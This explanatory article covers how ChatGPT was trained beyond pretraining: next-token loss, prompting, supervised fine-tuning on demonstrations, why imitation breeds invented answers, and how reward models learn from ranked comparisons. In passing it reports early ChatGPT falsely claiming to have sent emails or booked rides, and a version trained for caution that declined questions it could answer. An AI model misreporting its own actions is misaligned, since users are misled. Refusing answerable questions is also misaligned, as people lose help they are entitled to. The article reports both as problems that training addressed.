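# How human feedback taught ChatGPT to converse, and what existing text could not supply

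## What does a model trained only on text do when someone talks to it?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It is built on a language model, a system that takes in text and produces more text. OpenAI first trained the model to continue text of all kinds. It then trained the model further on example conversations that people wrote and on people's rankings of the model's replies from best to worst. Training on such rankings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A common explanation for the extra training is that existing text, meaning text that people wrote for other purposes before the project began, cannot teach a machine to converse. How far this is true depends on what a model does when it has learned only from existing text.

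### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first phase of training, it learns one task, which is to predict the next token from the ones before it. OpenAI first tried RLHF for general instructions on GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, puts its pretraining at 300 billion tokens. A model that has been pretrained but not trained as an assistant is called a base model.

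The training works by correction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log (probability the model gave to the token that came next)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5, 2.30 for one at 0.1 and 4.61 for one at 0.01. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Nobody has to mark answers, because the text already contains them. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that a model trained this way ends up "very calibrated". This means roughly that what the model rates at 30% turns up about 30% of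 the time.

To generate text with such a model, a program gives it a prompt, and the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The program draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back in to get the next token. Early draws matter a good deal because later tokens will fit them. If the first token after a question happens to be "Does", the text will probably continue with a second question.

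### One question, three continuations

If someone asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it may well produce more requests of the same kind, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave this example to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike attributed this behavior to pattern-guessing, as if the request were text on a random webpage.

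Leike was describing what the model might do, on the day his company announced its replacement. Actual output is better evidence, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a fair amount of it. The paper is about InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, also in French. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it listed other questions, including how to get away with murder. When asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it gave four multiple-choice options and no answer, though it did answer that prompt about half the time. The researchers chose these prompts to make a point, but they did not select among the outputs. They also did not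 word the prompts to help GPT-3, which matters when interpreting its outputs.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, lists what may follow a question in ordinary writing: an answer, more questions, or a remark that the question is important and came up in a particular context. Exam papers and lists of frequently asked questions, for example, contain many questions that follow other questions. A model that continues a question in any of these ways is working as trained, because the loss measures only how plausible the continuation is.

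Suppose the question of how to get red wine out of a carpet appears many times in the training text. More questions follow it 60% of the time, a curt answer ("Salt.") 30% of the time, and a helpful answer, with the steps in order and a warning about wool, 10% of the time. The loss on a whole continuation is the sum of the losses on its tokens, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. We can therefore treat each kind of continuation as one unit and compare a few possible models.

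| Probability of more questions / curt answer / helpful answer | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 (same shares as the text) | 0.90 |
| 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 (nearly always the commonest) | 1.85 |
| 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.80 (mostly helpful) | 2.09 |

A model has the lowest average loss when the probability it gives each continuation equals that continuation's share in the text. If the ratio of share to probability is higher for one continuation than for another, moving a little probability to the one with the higher ratio lowers the loss. No such improvement is possible only when all the ratios are equal, and since the shares and the probabilities each add up to one, equal ratios mean that they match. A well-trained base model therefore gives the helpful answer about one time in ten. If it began to give it eight times in ten, further pretraining on the same text would bring the rate back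 down.

Making the sampling less random doesn't help either. Programs that draw tokens usually have a setting called temperature, and values below 1 exaggerate the differences between probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.7 for their GPT-3 samples because the model did poorly at high temperatures. If the first token determined which of the three continuations followed the carpet question, the helpful answer would become rarer at that setting because it was the least likely of the three. Their probabilities would change from 60, 30 and 10% to about 69, 26 and 5%.

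### A chat is a transcript

A language model handles conversation as it does any other text, by continuing it. A program writes the chat as a transcript, with a label before each speaker's words, and ends it with the label of the next speaker. The model then continues from there.

People were doing this with GPT-3 well before ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues list sample prompts modelled on real use, one of which opens with "The following is a conversation with an AI assistant." It describes the assistant as helpful, creative, clever and very friendly, gives a short exchange between "Human" and "AI", and breaks off just after an "AI" label. The most likely text at that point is something a friendly assistant would say. Another prompt introduces Marv, a chatbot that answers reluctantly and sarcastically, and shows two of his replies. A third sets up a conversation with an enlightened Buddha.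 The assistant in such a chat is a character in a document, and the same model produces a different character if the opening paragraph changes.

In a transcript, the human's next line follows the assistant's, so a base model will readily write both. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 wrote a new question about socks, answered it, and then wrote and answered another. Chat systems prevent this with an end marker, a special token that closes a turn. When the model produces the marker, the program stops generating tokens and lets the user reply. The marker has a probability at every step like any other token, so the model also has to learn where a reply ends.

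When the user replies, the program adds the reply to the transcript and feeds the whole transcript to the model again. The model's parameters do not change while it generates text, and most models have no long-term memory that they can edit, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out. The model appears to remember the conversation only because it receives the transcript each time.

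### Prompting, and why it was awkward

The friendly-assistant paragraph is an instance of prompting, which means writing the input so that its most natural continuation is the text one wants. The GPT-3 paper distinguishes three versions. In zero-shot prompting, the input contains only an instruction. One-shot prompting adds a single worked example, and few-shot prompting adds as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the examples as providing a pattern that maps inputs to outputs. On CoQA, a test of question answering, GPT-3's score rose from 81.5 with no examples to 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several.

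The carpet question shows why this works. If five other household questions come before it, each followed by a careful answer, the input resembles a good advice column rather than a bare list of queries. In such columns a helpful answer usually follows each question, so its probability rises far above 10%, although the model's parameters haven't changed. The shares of 60, 30 and 10% apply to the question on its own, because the model's probabilities always depend on all the preceding text.

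A user of GPT-3 could get helpful answers, but it took skill. Schulman told Patel that base models "basically do autocomplete", so users needed a very good prompt with some examples in it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes coaxing GPT-3 with carefully engineered prompts. The InstructGPT paper includes sample prompts for both models. Someone who wanted a simple summary from InstructGPT could write "Summarize this for a second-grade student" and paste in the text. To get the same summary from GPT-3, the user had to invent a document in which the summary would come next. In the GPT-3 prompt, the writer's second grader has asked what a passage means. The passage follows, and then the writer reports having rephrased it in plain terms, in a sentence that ends with a colon.

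Writing a good prompt was laborious even for experts. To compare GPT-3 fairly with InstructGPT, two of the paper's authors each spent an hour competing to find the best text to put before GPT-3's instructions. The winning text helped, but evaluators still preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time, compared with 85% against plain GPT-3. Most people with a question will not spend an hour on a preamble, so Goldberg's complaint that prompting is inconvenient for non-experts seems, if anything, too mild.

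### Changing the model instead of the prompt

The alternative is to change the model so that the bare question is enough. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further, on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of data, until it behaves as its makers would like. This takes far less computing than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, fine-tuning it on human-written examples took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60. One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second.

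Some fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss and changes only the text. Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a reward, a number that measures how good a reply was after the model has produced it. The next-token loss checks each prediction against text that somebody has already written, whereas a reward requires only some kind of judge to score what the model wrote. Training aims to raise the average reward by changing the model's policy. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do, and a language model's policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. For the carpet question, the base model's policy is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

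OpenAI trained ChatGPT in three stages. First, people wrote conversations showing how an assistant should reply, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, people ranked alternative replies from the model, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scores replies. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model towards replies with high scores. Most of this method was several years old. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human feedback to train simple simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2019, training them to continue text in a given style and to summarize, and Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it for summaries again in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues used the method of those two papers to train InstructGPT, which they described in March 2022, and extended it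 from summaries to nearly anything a customer might type. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with slightly different data collection, on a newer base model from the GPT-3.5 series (OpenAI, 2022).

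## What did hand-written conversations teach ChatGPT, and where did they fall short?

The first stage of ChatGPT's extra training was supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, which uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but applies it to demonstrations. These are replies or conversations that people write to show the model what to do. For the carpet question, the demonstration would be the helpful answer. That answer followed the question only 10% of the time in the pretraining text, but it follows every time in the demonstrations, so the model now minimizes its loss by nearly always giving it.

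### A small set of examples

The trainers who made demonstrations for ChatGPT wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI gave them model-written suggestions to help them compose the replies. OpenAI then mixed the new dialogues with the InstructGPT demonstrations, converted into dialogue form. It did not publish the size of the new set, so the InstructGPT data are the best guide to its scale.

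Ouyang and colleagues had 12,725 training prompts, with a demonstration for each. Customers had submitted 1,430 of them through OpenAI's API, the service that lets outside developers use its models, and contractors had written the other 11,295. OpenAI had to start with invented prompts because people didn't often send plain instructions to GPT-3. Some of the contractors' prompts were arbitrary tasks, and some were based on uses people had named when applying for API access. For others, a contractor wrote one instruction and several worked examples of it, and the researchers turned these into several training items by hiding a different answer each time, so the contractors thought up fewer than 11,295 separate tasks.

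The replies were short, with a median of 18 tokens (about a dozen words) for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers'. Many of the invented tasks presumably needed only a label, such as "positive" for a cheerful tweet. Multiplying the number of prompts by the mean length of a reply (38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers') gives a total of about 555,000 tokens. GPT-3's pretraining text was about 540,000 times longer.

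In January 2022, OpenAI reported that people judged 81.1% of GPT-3's outputs appropriate for a customer assistant, compared with 88.0% for models fine-tuned only on demonstrations (SFT) and 90.2% for InstructGPT. On this measure, the small set of demonstrations accounted for about three quarters of the improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT.

The choice of tasks mattered more than the number of examples. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language-processing tasks with instructions attached, using about a million examples from each. Evaluators preferred the resulting models' output to the SFT model's only 30% of the time for FLAN and 27% for T0. The researchers attribute this to the collections favoring tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers wanted,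 while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### Why chat was easier to demonstrate

InstructGPT's contractors had the awkward job of working out what the writer of each prompt wanted. A prompt might be an instruction, a few examples with the last answer missing, or the opening of a story. The contractors classed 17.9% of the SFT training prompts as text to continue and 5.1% as ambiguous. One of the paper's sample prompts, modelled on real use, is just "start with where". OpenAI told contractors to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, but many of the prompts they kept must have been somewhat unclear too.

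John Schulman told Patel that completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" is a poorly defined task, which confuses both the model and the person who has to write or label the replies. With chat, he said, people already had an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like, so they could more easily see what the model was supposed to do. As a result, the model had a more coherent personality and behaved sensibly more often. Schulman offered this as a recollection, without measurements, but it's plausible. If two trainers have different ideas of what "start with where" requires, their demonstrations teach the model different things. In a conversation, they could both reply by asking what the user meant.

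Schulman also said that OpenAI's work on chat grew out of WebGPT, a system he had worked on that answered questions by browsing the web. He found that question answering works best as a conversation, because users want to ask follow-up questions and the model sometimes needs to ask one itself. For a while OpenAI developed the chat model and the instruction-following models separately. The instruction-following models were good at writing and poetry, whereas the chat model was better at facts and at recognizing its own limits. OpenAI mixed the two sets of data to try to combine these strengths.

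Patel asked whether an outsider could have built ChatGPT by fine-tuning one of OpenAI's models. Schulman thought that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something fairly close, but that a single round of training on purely human-written data would not have been enough. There are several arguments for why demonstrations are not enough, some better than others.

### Only good replies

A demonstration shows the model one good reply. It gives no information about which other replies are bad.

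Suppose that, before training, a model asked about a stained carpet gives a probability of 5% to "Blot it and cover it with salt" and 5% to "Scrub it hard with bleach". The first is decent advice, but the second could ruin the carpet. A trainer then writes a third reply, about soda water. Training makes the trainer's reply more probable, and since probabilities add up to one, the other replies must become less probable in total. The loss doesn't distinguish between the salt and bleach replies, because the trainer wrote neither. In a real network, the salt reply may benefit from its resemblance to the trainer's reply, but only as a side effect. A person who compared the two replies and chose the salt would show the model directly which one is better.

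Goldberg explains this with learning theory. A learner who sees only correct examples depends entirely on the teacher who picks them. A careless or hostile teacher can leave the learner with a wrong rule by withholding the examples that would expose it. If the learner can try out an answer and be told it is wrong, the teacher can no longer hide the mistake. This assumes that the teacher judges truthfully, which Goldberg considers reasonable in a theoretical argument.

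When asked about eating socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including that the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model accepts false premises because few of its training prompts contained any. It made this mistake even though it had been through reinforcement learning as well as SFT, and so had received negative feedback. A judge can correct only the replies that the model produces in training, and those depend on the prompts. If no prompt resembles the sock question, neither demonstrations nor rankings will cover it.

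### Writing and judging

People can often recognize a good reply more easily than they can write one. Many who couldn't write a decent sonnet or a clear explanation of inflation can still say which of two is better. A model that perfectly imitates its trainers will write only as well as they do and will repeat their lapses. If trainers judge replies instead, they can reward one that is better than anything they would have written.

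OpenAI's own work gives only indirect evidence that judgements are easier to collect than written demonstrations. InstructGPT's training data had about 33,000 prompts with rankings and 13,000 with demonstrations, which fits this idea, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for the difference. OpenAI also gave ChatGPT's trainers model-written suggestions, which suggests that they found it hard to write replies unaided.

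The advantage shrinks when a reply contains facts that the judge would have to look up. Schulman said in a talk that raters make mistakes because they don't always have the information to verify a statement, according to a summary by the AI news site The Decoder. He added that it was getting "really hard for labelers to keep up with the models". Long answers are especially hard to judge because they are rarely wrong throughout. A hundred lines of code may contain one error, and a person who could have written those lines correctly might still miss it.

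### Other people's wording

There are many good ways to explain how to get wine out of a carpet, but a demonstration contains only one. The next-token loss penalizes the model for every departure from that wording, even if the model's version is equally good. Goldberg considers this the most intuitive argument against demonstrations, but he isn't convinced by it, because supervised training works very well in practice.

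A detail from InstructGPT's training supports both halves of his view. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the demonstrations 16 times over. After the first pass, its loss began to rise on demonstrations it hadn't trained on, meaning that it was getting worse at predicting what a contractor would write. That is usually the sign to stop, but they continued because people's ratings of the replies kept improving, as did the scores from a model trained to predict those ratings. Training on human wording therefore produced good replies, even though the loss on that wording was a poor measure of how good they were.

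Schulman's version of the argument is about ability instead of variety. He told Patel that a model has difficulty fitting even excellent human-written data perfectly, because it may not be able to produce such text itself. His remedy was several rounds of training that used the model's own outputs. OpenAI did this with reinforcement learning, but a developer could instead have people edit the model's replies, train on the edited versions, and repeat. An edited reply stays close to what the model would write anyway, so the model can learn the correction without also having to learn a human writer's style. The suggestions that OpenAI gave its trainers may have had a similar effect on ChatGPT's demonstrations, although OpenAI describes them only as a writing aid.

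Repeated rounds also deal with a second problem. A model training on demonstrations predicts every token from words that a person wrote, but when it answers a user, it continues from its own words. If it writes something that no trainer would have written, it then has to continue from a kind of text that the demonstrations never contained. If this happens once in every 100 tokens on average, 63% of 100-token replies will contain at least one such departure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Schulman listed this in his talk among the causes of invented answers, since a model that has made a mistake tends to continue it. Training on the model's own outputs exposes these situations so that people can correct them.

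Training on demonstrations alone has an older name, behavior cloning, which comes from robotics and game playing. Researchers are still working out when it is enough. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a theoretical case for training on the model's own outputs when the expert's feedback is noisy.

### A question the model can answer and one it cannot

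The remaining argument is that supervised training misleads the model about facts, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, not on what the human demonstrator knows. OpenAI made this argument in the post that launched ChatGPT. Schulman developed it in his April 2023 talk, and Goldberg, writing the same month, calls it the core reason for using reinforcement learning. In this argument, the model knows a fact if pretraining has left it able to produce that fact reliably when asked.

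Schulman's first example is a demonstration that asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and answers "Sci-Fi". The model has already seen this fact many times in pretraining, so the demonstration only teaches it to answer the question with what it knows.

His second example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, which is "Solo". Suppose that the film is missing from the pretraining text and that the model would usually guess the title wrong, even though the question hints at it. The trainer knows the film and writes down the correct title. The model can fit this demonstration by memorizing the title, which does no harm but won't help with other questions. Or it can learn a more general habit of producing a plausible title even when it doesn't know the right one. Fine-tuning is meant to make the model generalize, so the second outcome is a real danger.

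A model that always states its best guess and a model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure behave alike on the *Star Wars* question, so the demonstration doesn't favor either. On the Han Solo question, the guessing model might give "Solo" a probability of 0.05, while the cautious model, which puts nearly all its probability on "I don't know", might give it 0.001. The loss would then be 3.0 for the guessing model and 6.9 for the cautious one, so training pushes the cautious model towards guessing, even though the trainer wrote nothing false.

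The reverse mistake is also possible. If a trainer writes "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could have answered correctly, training pushes the model to withhold facts it has learned. Trainers can't avoid either mistake by being careful, because they can't see which facts the model has learned.

A reward works differently because it applies to the model's own answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. If the model has probability p of being right, its average score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is more than 75%.

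| | Genre of *Star Wars* | Film about Han Solo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model's best guess is right | 98% | 5% |
| What the demonstration trains the model to do | Answer | Answer |
| Average score for answering | 0.92 | −2.80 |
| Score for "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The model gets the best average score only by answering the first question and declining the second. The person who sets the rewards needs to know the right answers, but doesn't need to know which of them the model has learned.

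This result depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer scores 0, the same as "I don't know", the best policy is to guess every time. Reinforcement learning would then encourage the model to make up answers, just as the demonstrations do. Goldberg recommends high scores for correct answers, fairly low ones for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors, but he admits this is hard to get right.

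### The same problem in a more general form

*behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, extends the argument beyond facts to anything the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't. A model that imitates people who have information it lacks must spread its probability over the replies they would write under each possibility, weighted by how likely that possibility is. This gives P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), where x is the reply and h is the hidden information. Drawing a reply from this distribution is the same as guessing h at random and then writing with the confidence of someone who has checked it.

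Invented answers sound confident because the model learned to answer from examples by trainers who knew the facts. If the model assigns equal probability to five film titles, it will normally pick one and state it without hesitation, as a trainer who knew the title would.

The post also gives an example with arithmetic. A model that imitates people will use a calculator when they would, even if its ability at mental arithmetic differs from theirs. If it is worse than they are, it will use the calculator too rarely, and if it is better, it will use the calculator when it doesn't need to.

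In ChatGPT's demonstrations, the same trainer wrote the user's question and the assistant's reply, so the trainer always knew what the question meant and had little reason to make the assistant ask for clarification. OpenAI's launch post lists among ChatGPT's faults that it usually guessed what the user intended when a question was ambiguous, when ideally it would have asked. OpenAI doesn't blame the way it collected the conversations, and the cause may lie elsewhere, but demonstrations written this way would be expected to encourage guessing.

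Existing text has the same defect. People write encyclopedia entries and forum answers from knowledge that a model may lack, and a base model learns to imitate their confidence. The post treats prompted GPT-3 as another case of behavior cloning. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, GPT-3 answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. The post argues that SFT fails to remove this existing habit of inventing answers and may strengthen it.

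### Do the measurements agree?

Soon after Goldberg published his essay, a commenter named eminorhan objected that in the InstructGPT paper's chart of invented facts, the SFT models do better than the models trained with reinforcement learning. The chart does show this. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement reports that, combined across model sizes, GPT-3 made up facts 41.4% of the time, SFT 7.8% and InstructGPT 17.2%. The paper, which followed in March, puts InstructGPT at 21%, which widens the gap. OpenAI doesn't explain why the two figures differ. If supervised training teaches models to make things up, it is odd that it cut the rate by four fifths and that further training with rewards then raised it.

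Another commenter, tomatopuree, replied that the charts in the paper's appendix separate the models by size, and that SFT's advantage is small and appears only at 175 billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the combined figures, which show a gap of 9 points. If the three sizes counted equally and SFT had no advantage at the other two, the gap at 175 billion would have to be about 28 points. The sizes may not have counted equally, but the reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

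The chart from Ouyang and colleagues counts invented facts only in tasks where the reply should contain nothing beyond the supplied text, such as summarizing an article or answering questions about it. In those tasks the trainer and the model have the same information, so the trainer's answers don't depend on knowledge the model lacks. Goldberg expects supervised training to work well on such tasks, which he separates from questions that rely on the model's memory. The rates for SFT are low, as he would expect.

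The paper also reports results on questions that came without a text to draw on. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, many of which invite answers based on popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. A trained model judged whether each answer was true, and whether it was both true and informative. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative.

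| | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts when the text was supplied (all sizes) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| True answers on TruthfulQA (largest models) | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| True and informative answers on TruthfulQA (largest models) | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

The models trained with reinforcement learning did much better here. A second version, which Ouyang and colleagues trained with rewards but without mixing in pretraining text, reached 75.2% on the last measure. The SFT model gave many more true answers than GPT-3, but nearly half of them told the user nothing, so it was barely more useful. Making the SFT model larger didn't help either. The smallest gave true and informative answers 26.7% of the time, about the same as the largest, while InstructGPT rose from 28.5% for its smallest model to 68.9% for its largest.

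That pattern suggests that SFT's low rate of invention in the first row may also be due to replies that contained too little information to include many errors. The SFT models had trained on very short demonstrations, and in a separate test of offensive language the researchers suspected that the SFT model was producing "very short or degenerate responses". I suspect that a fair amount of SFT's advantage comes from brevity, but we can't tell how much because the researchers don't report the rate of invented facts per sentence.

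None of these comparisons isolates the mechanism that Schulman described. TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model repeats common myths, which it can do even if its pretraining text also contained the correct answer. The SFT model in the comparison also differed from the one that reinforcement learning started from. Ouyang and colleagues trained the comparison model for 16 passes over the demonstrations, but trained the starting model for only two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. A proper test would fine-tune copies of one model on question sets that differ only in how many questions the model could already answer correctly, then count invented answers to new questions. The InstructGPT results are consistent with Schulman's argument, but they would look much the same if rewards improved truthfulness for some other reason.

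Two commenters also objected to the reasoning itself. rama100 pointed out that training on the Han Solo demonstration makes "Solo" more probable next time, which is what we want. KastanDay argued that if fine-tuning changes all the parameters, it can add the fact to the model just as pretraining would. Both are right about the single fact, but a few thousand demonstrations can't supply every fact that users will ask about. OpenAI noted in its announcement of InstructGPT that the extra training was too small, compared with pretraining, to teach the model much that was new. A habit of answering, however, applies to every question and takes far fewer examples to learn. It remains uncertain how strongly demonstrations with unfamiliar answers spread this habit to other questions, and arguments alone won't settle that.

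### Learning when to say "I don't know"

Schulman told Patel about an apparent counterexample. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber, because that is how an obliging assistant would talk. OpenAI wrote about 30 examples, as he remembered it, in which the assistant explained that it couldn't do such things. Even mixed in with all the other data, these were enough to stop the false claims, including claims about abilities the examples hadn't mentioned.

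So demonstrations can teach a model some of its limits with very little effort. For example, the trainers knew that ChatGPT couldn't send email, and this was true in every conversation. But gaps in a model's knowledge vary from question to question, and no trainer can see them. Goldberg notes that demonstrations could teach a model never to answer questions about people, but that this is a crude substitute for declining when the model doesn't know the answer.

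In his talk, Schulman proposed using demonstrations to show the model how to express doubt, challenge a premise and admit an error, then using reinforcement learning to teach it when to do each. The order matters because a reward can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally, so a model that never produces "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it.

The proposal assumes that the model has some internal indication of whether it knows an answer. Schulman thought it does, at least for simple questions, and the TruthfulQA scores offer some support. In one version of the test, Ouyang and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. The largest SFT model's false answers fell from 48.5% to 14.8%, while its true and informative answers fell only from 27.1% to 20.6%. If it had declined at random, both would have fallen in the same proportion.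 The model trained with rewards but without the pretraining text was about as selective, and its false answers fell from 24.5% to 5.6%. SFT seems to have left at least some of this indication intact, and the instruction seems to have made the model use it. But InstructGPT's false answers rose from 28.8% to 39.0% under the same instruction, for no obvious reason.

Training can also make a model too cautious. OpenAI reported that when it trained ChatGPT to be more careful, the model declined questions it could answer correctly. InstructGPT had already shown a mild form of this. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict accurately what would happen to the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

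A model can copy the same capital letters and polite apology from thirty examples or three thousand, but to learn when an apology is warranted, it needs someone to judge its own answers correctly. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that its reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". The rewards came from people's rankings, which record which of two answers a person preferred, but not how much better it was or whether either was correct. Whether a rater ranks "I don't know" above a fluent but wrong film title therefore depends on whether they have heard of the film or look it up.

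## What does the signal from human raters look like?

ChatGPT's rankings came from conversations between the chatbot and its raters, whom OpenAI called AI trainers. OpenAI picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked raters to rank them from best to worst. Suppose a rater had asked about a wine stain and then mentioned that the carpet was wool. If OpenAI picked the chatbot's next message, the ranking would show which version dealt best with the wool. Because raters compared versions of one message at a time, the ranking wouldn't show whether the whole conversation had gone well.

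OpenAI ran several rounds of ranking and training for ChatGPT but did not publish how many raters or rankings it used, so InstructGPT is again the best guide.

### The raters and their instructions

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The same contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the replies. Applicants took a screening test in which they flagged text that might upset people and ranked some model replies, and the researchers checked how often these judgments matched their own. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and a mark of 6, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice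 subjectively.

Nineteen raters answered a survey. About three quarters were under 35, and 17 of the 19 had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each and Americans 17%. All the respondents said the instructions were clear, and about a third found the work repetitive. Because the test favored people who ranked replies as the researchers did, the rankings partly reflect the researchers' taste. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe InstructGPT as following the preferences of a specific group of people rather than human values in general.

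The instructions called for replies that were helpful, truthful and harmless. According to an excerpt OpenAI published from the version for its final evaluations, a helpful reply answers the question the user meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful reply corrects the false premise rather than saying "It's not totally clear." In borderline cases, raters were to choose the reply they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

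In those evaluations, truth and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness, but OpenAI told the raters to put helpfulness first when they were producing the training data. The order matters when a user asks for something harmful, since the most helpful reply may be the most dangerous. OpenAI said the alternative, teaching the model when to refuse, involved difficult design decisions that it left for later.

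As with the demonstrations, the raters sometimes had to guess what a user wanted. They marked 7.9% of the prompts in the ranking data as ambiguous. A ranking therefore records what a rater thought the user would like, which may differ from what the user actually liked.

Each rater first went through the replies to a prompt one at a time, giving each a mark from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. The rater then ranked all the replies together, with ties allowed. The reward model, which learns to score replies, trained only on the rankings.

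### From a ranking to a score

Each rater ranked four to nine replies to a prompt. The training set contained 33,207 prompts, or roughly 830 for each of the 40 raters. Customers submitted 26,584 of the prompts, and contractors wrote the rest. Most of the replies came from models trained only on demonstrations, and some came from models that had also been through reinforcement learning.

A ranking records many comparisons at once. If a rater puts four replies in order, we know which one they preferred in each of the six pairs. Nine replies give 36 pairs, and K replies give K(K − 1)/2, so the whole set contained between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before OpenAI dropped the ties. Ranking also saves reading, because a rater who judged the 36 pairs separately would have to look at 72 replies instead of nine.

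The reward model was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. The researchers replaced its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. The model reads a prompt and a reply, and the number it produces is the reply's score. The researchers also tried a reward model with 175 billion parameters, but its training could be unstable.

No rater ever supplied a score for the model to copy. It learned its scores from the comparisons, using this loss:

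loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the reply the rater preferred (the winner), r_l is the score of the other reply (the loser), and σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term σ(r_w − r_l) is the probability, according to the reward model, that a rater would prefer the winner. As in pretraining, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

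Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to "Blot it and cover it with salt" and 0.2 to "Scrub it hard with bleach". The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a rater will choose the salt answer. The loss is 0.37 if the rater chooses that answer and 1.17 if the rater chooses the bleach answer.

| Lead of one reply over the other | Chance that a rater prefers it | Loss if the rater does | Loss if the rater doesn't |
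|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The size of the push equals the probability the model had given to the rater choosing the other answer, so it is 0.31 if the rater chooses the salt and 0.69 if the rater chooses the bleach. If 69 raters out of 100 prefer the salt, the pushes balance and the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is 0.8. A base model learns to match probabilities to shares in the same way during pretraining.

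*Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book's course traces the formula to a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. Chess ratings use nearly the same idea. A player's rating has meaning only in relation to other ratings, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Reward scores are relative in the same way. If we add 5 to both scores in the carpet example, the difference is still 0.8 and the loss is still 0.37, so the comparisons don't determine whether a good reply should score 1 or 1,000,001. OpenAI needed to fix the zero point before it could use the scores as rewards, so it added a constant that made the average score of the human-written demonstrations zero. A positive score then means the reward model rates a reply above the average demonstration.

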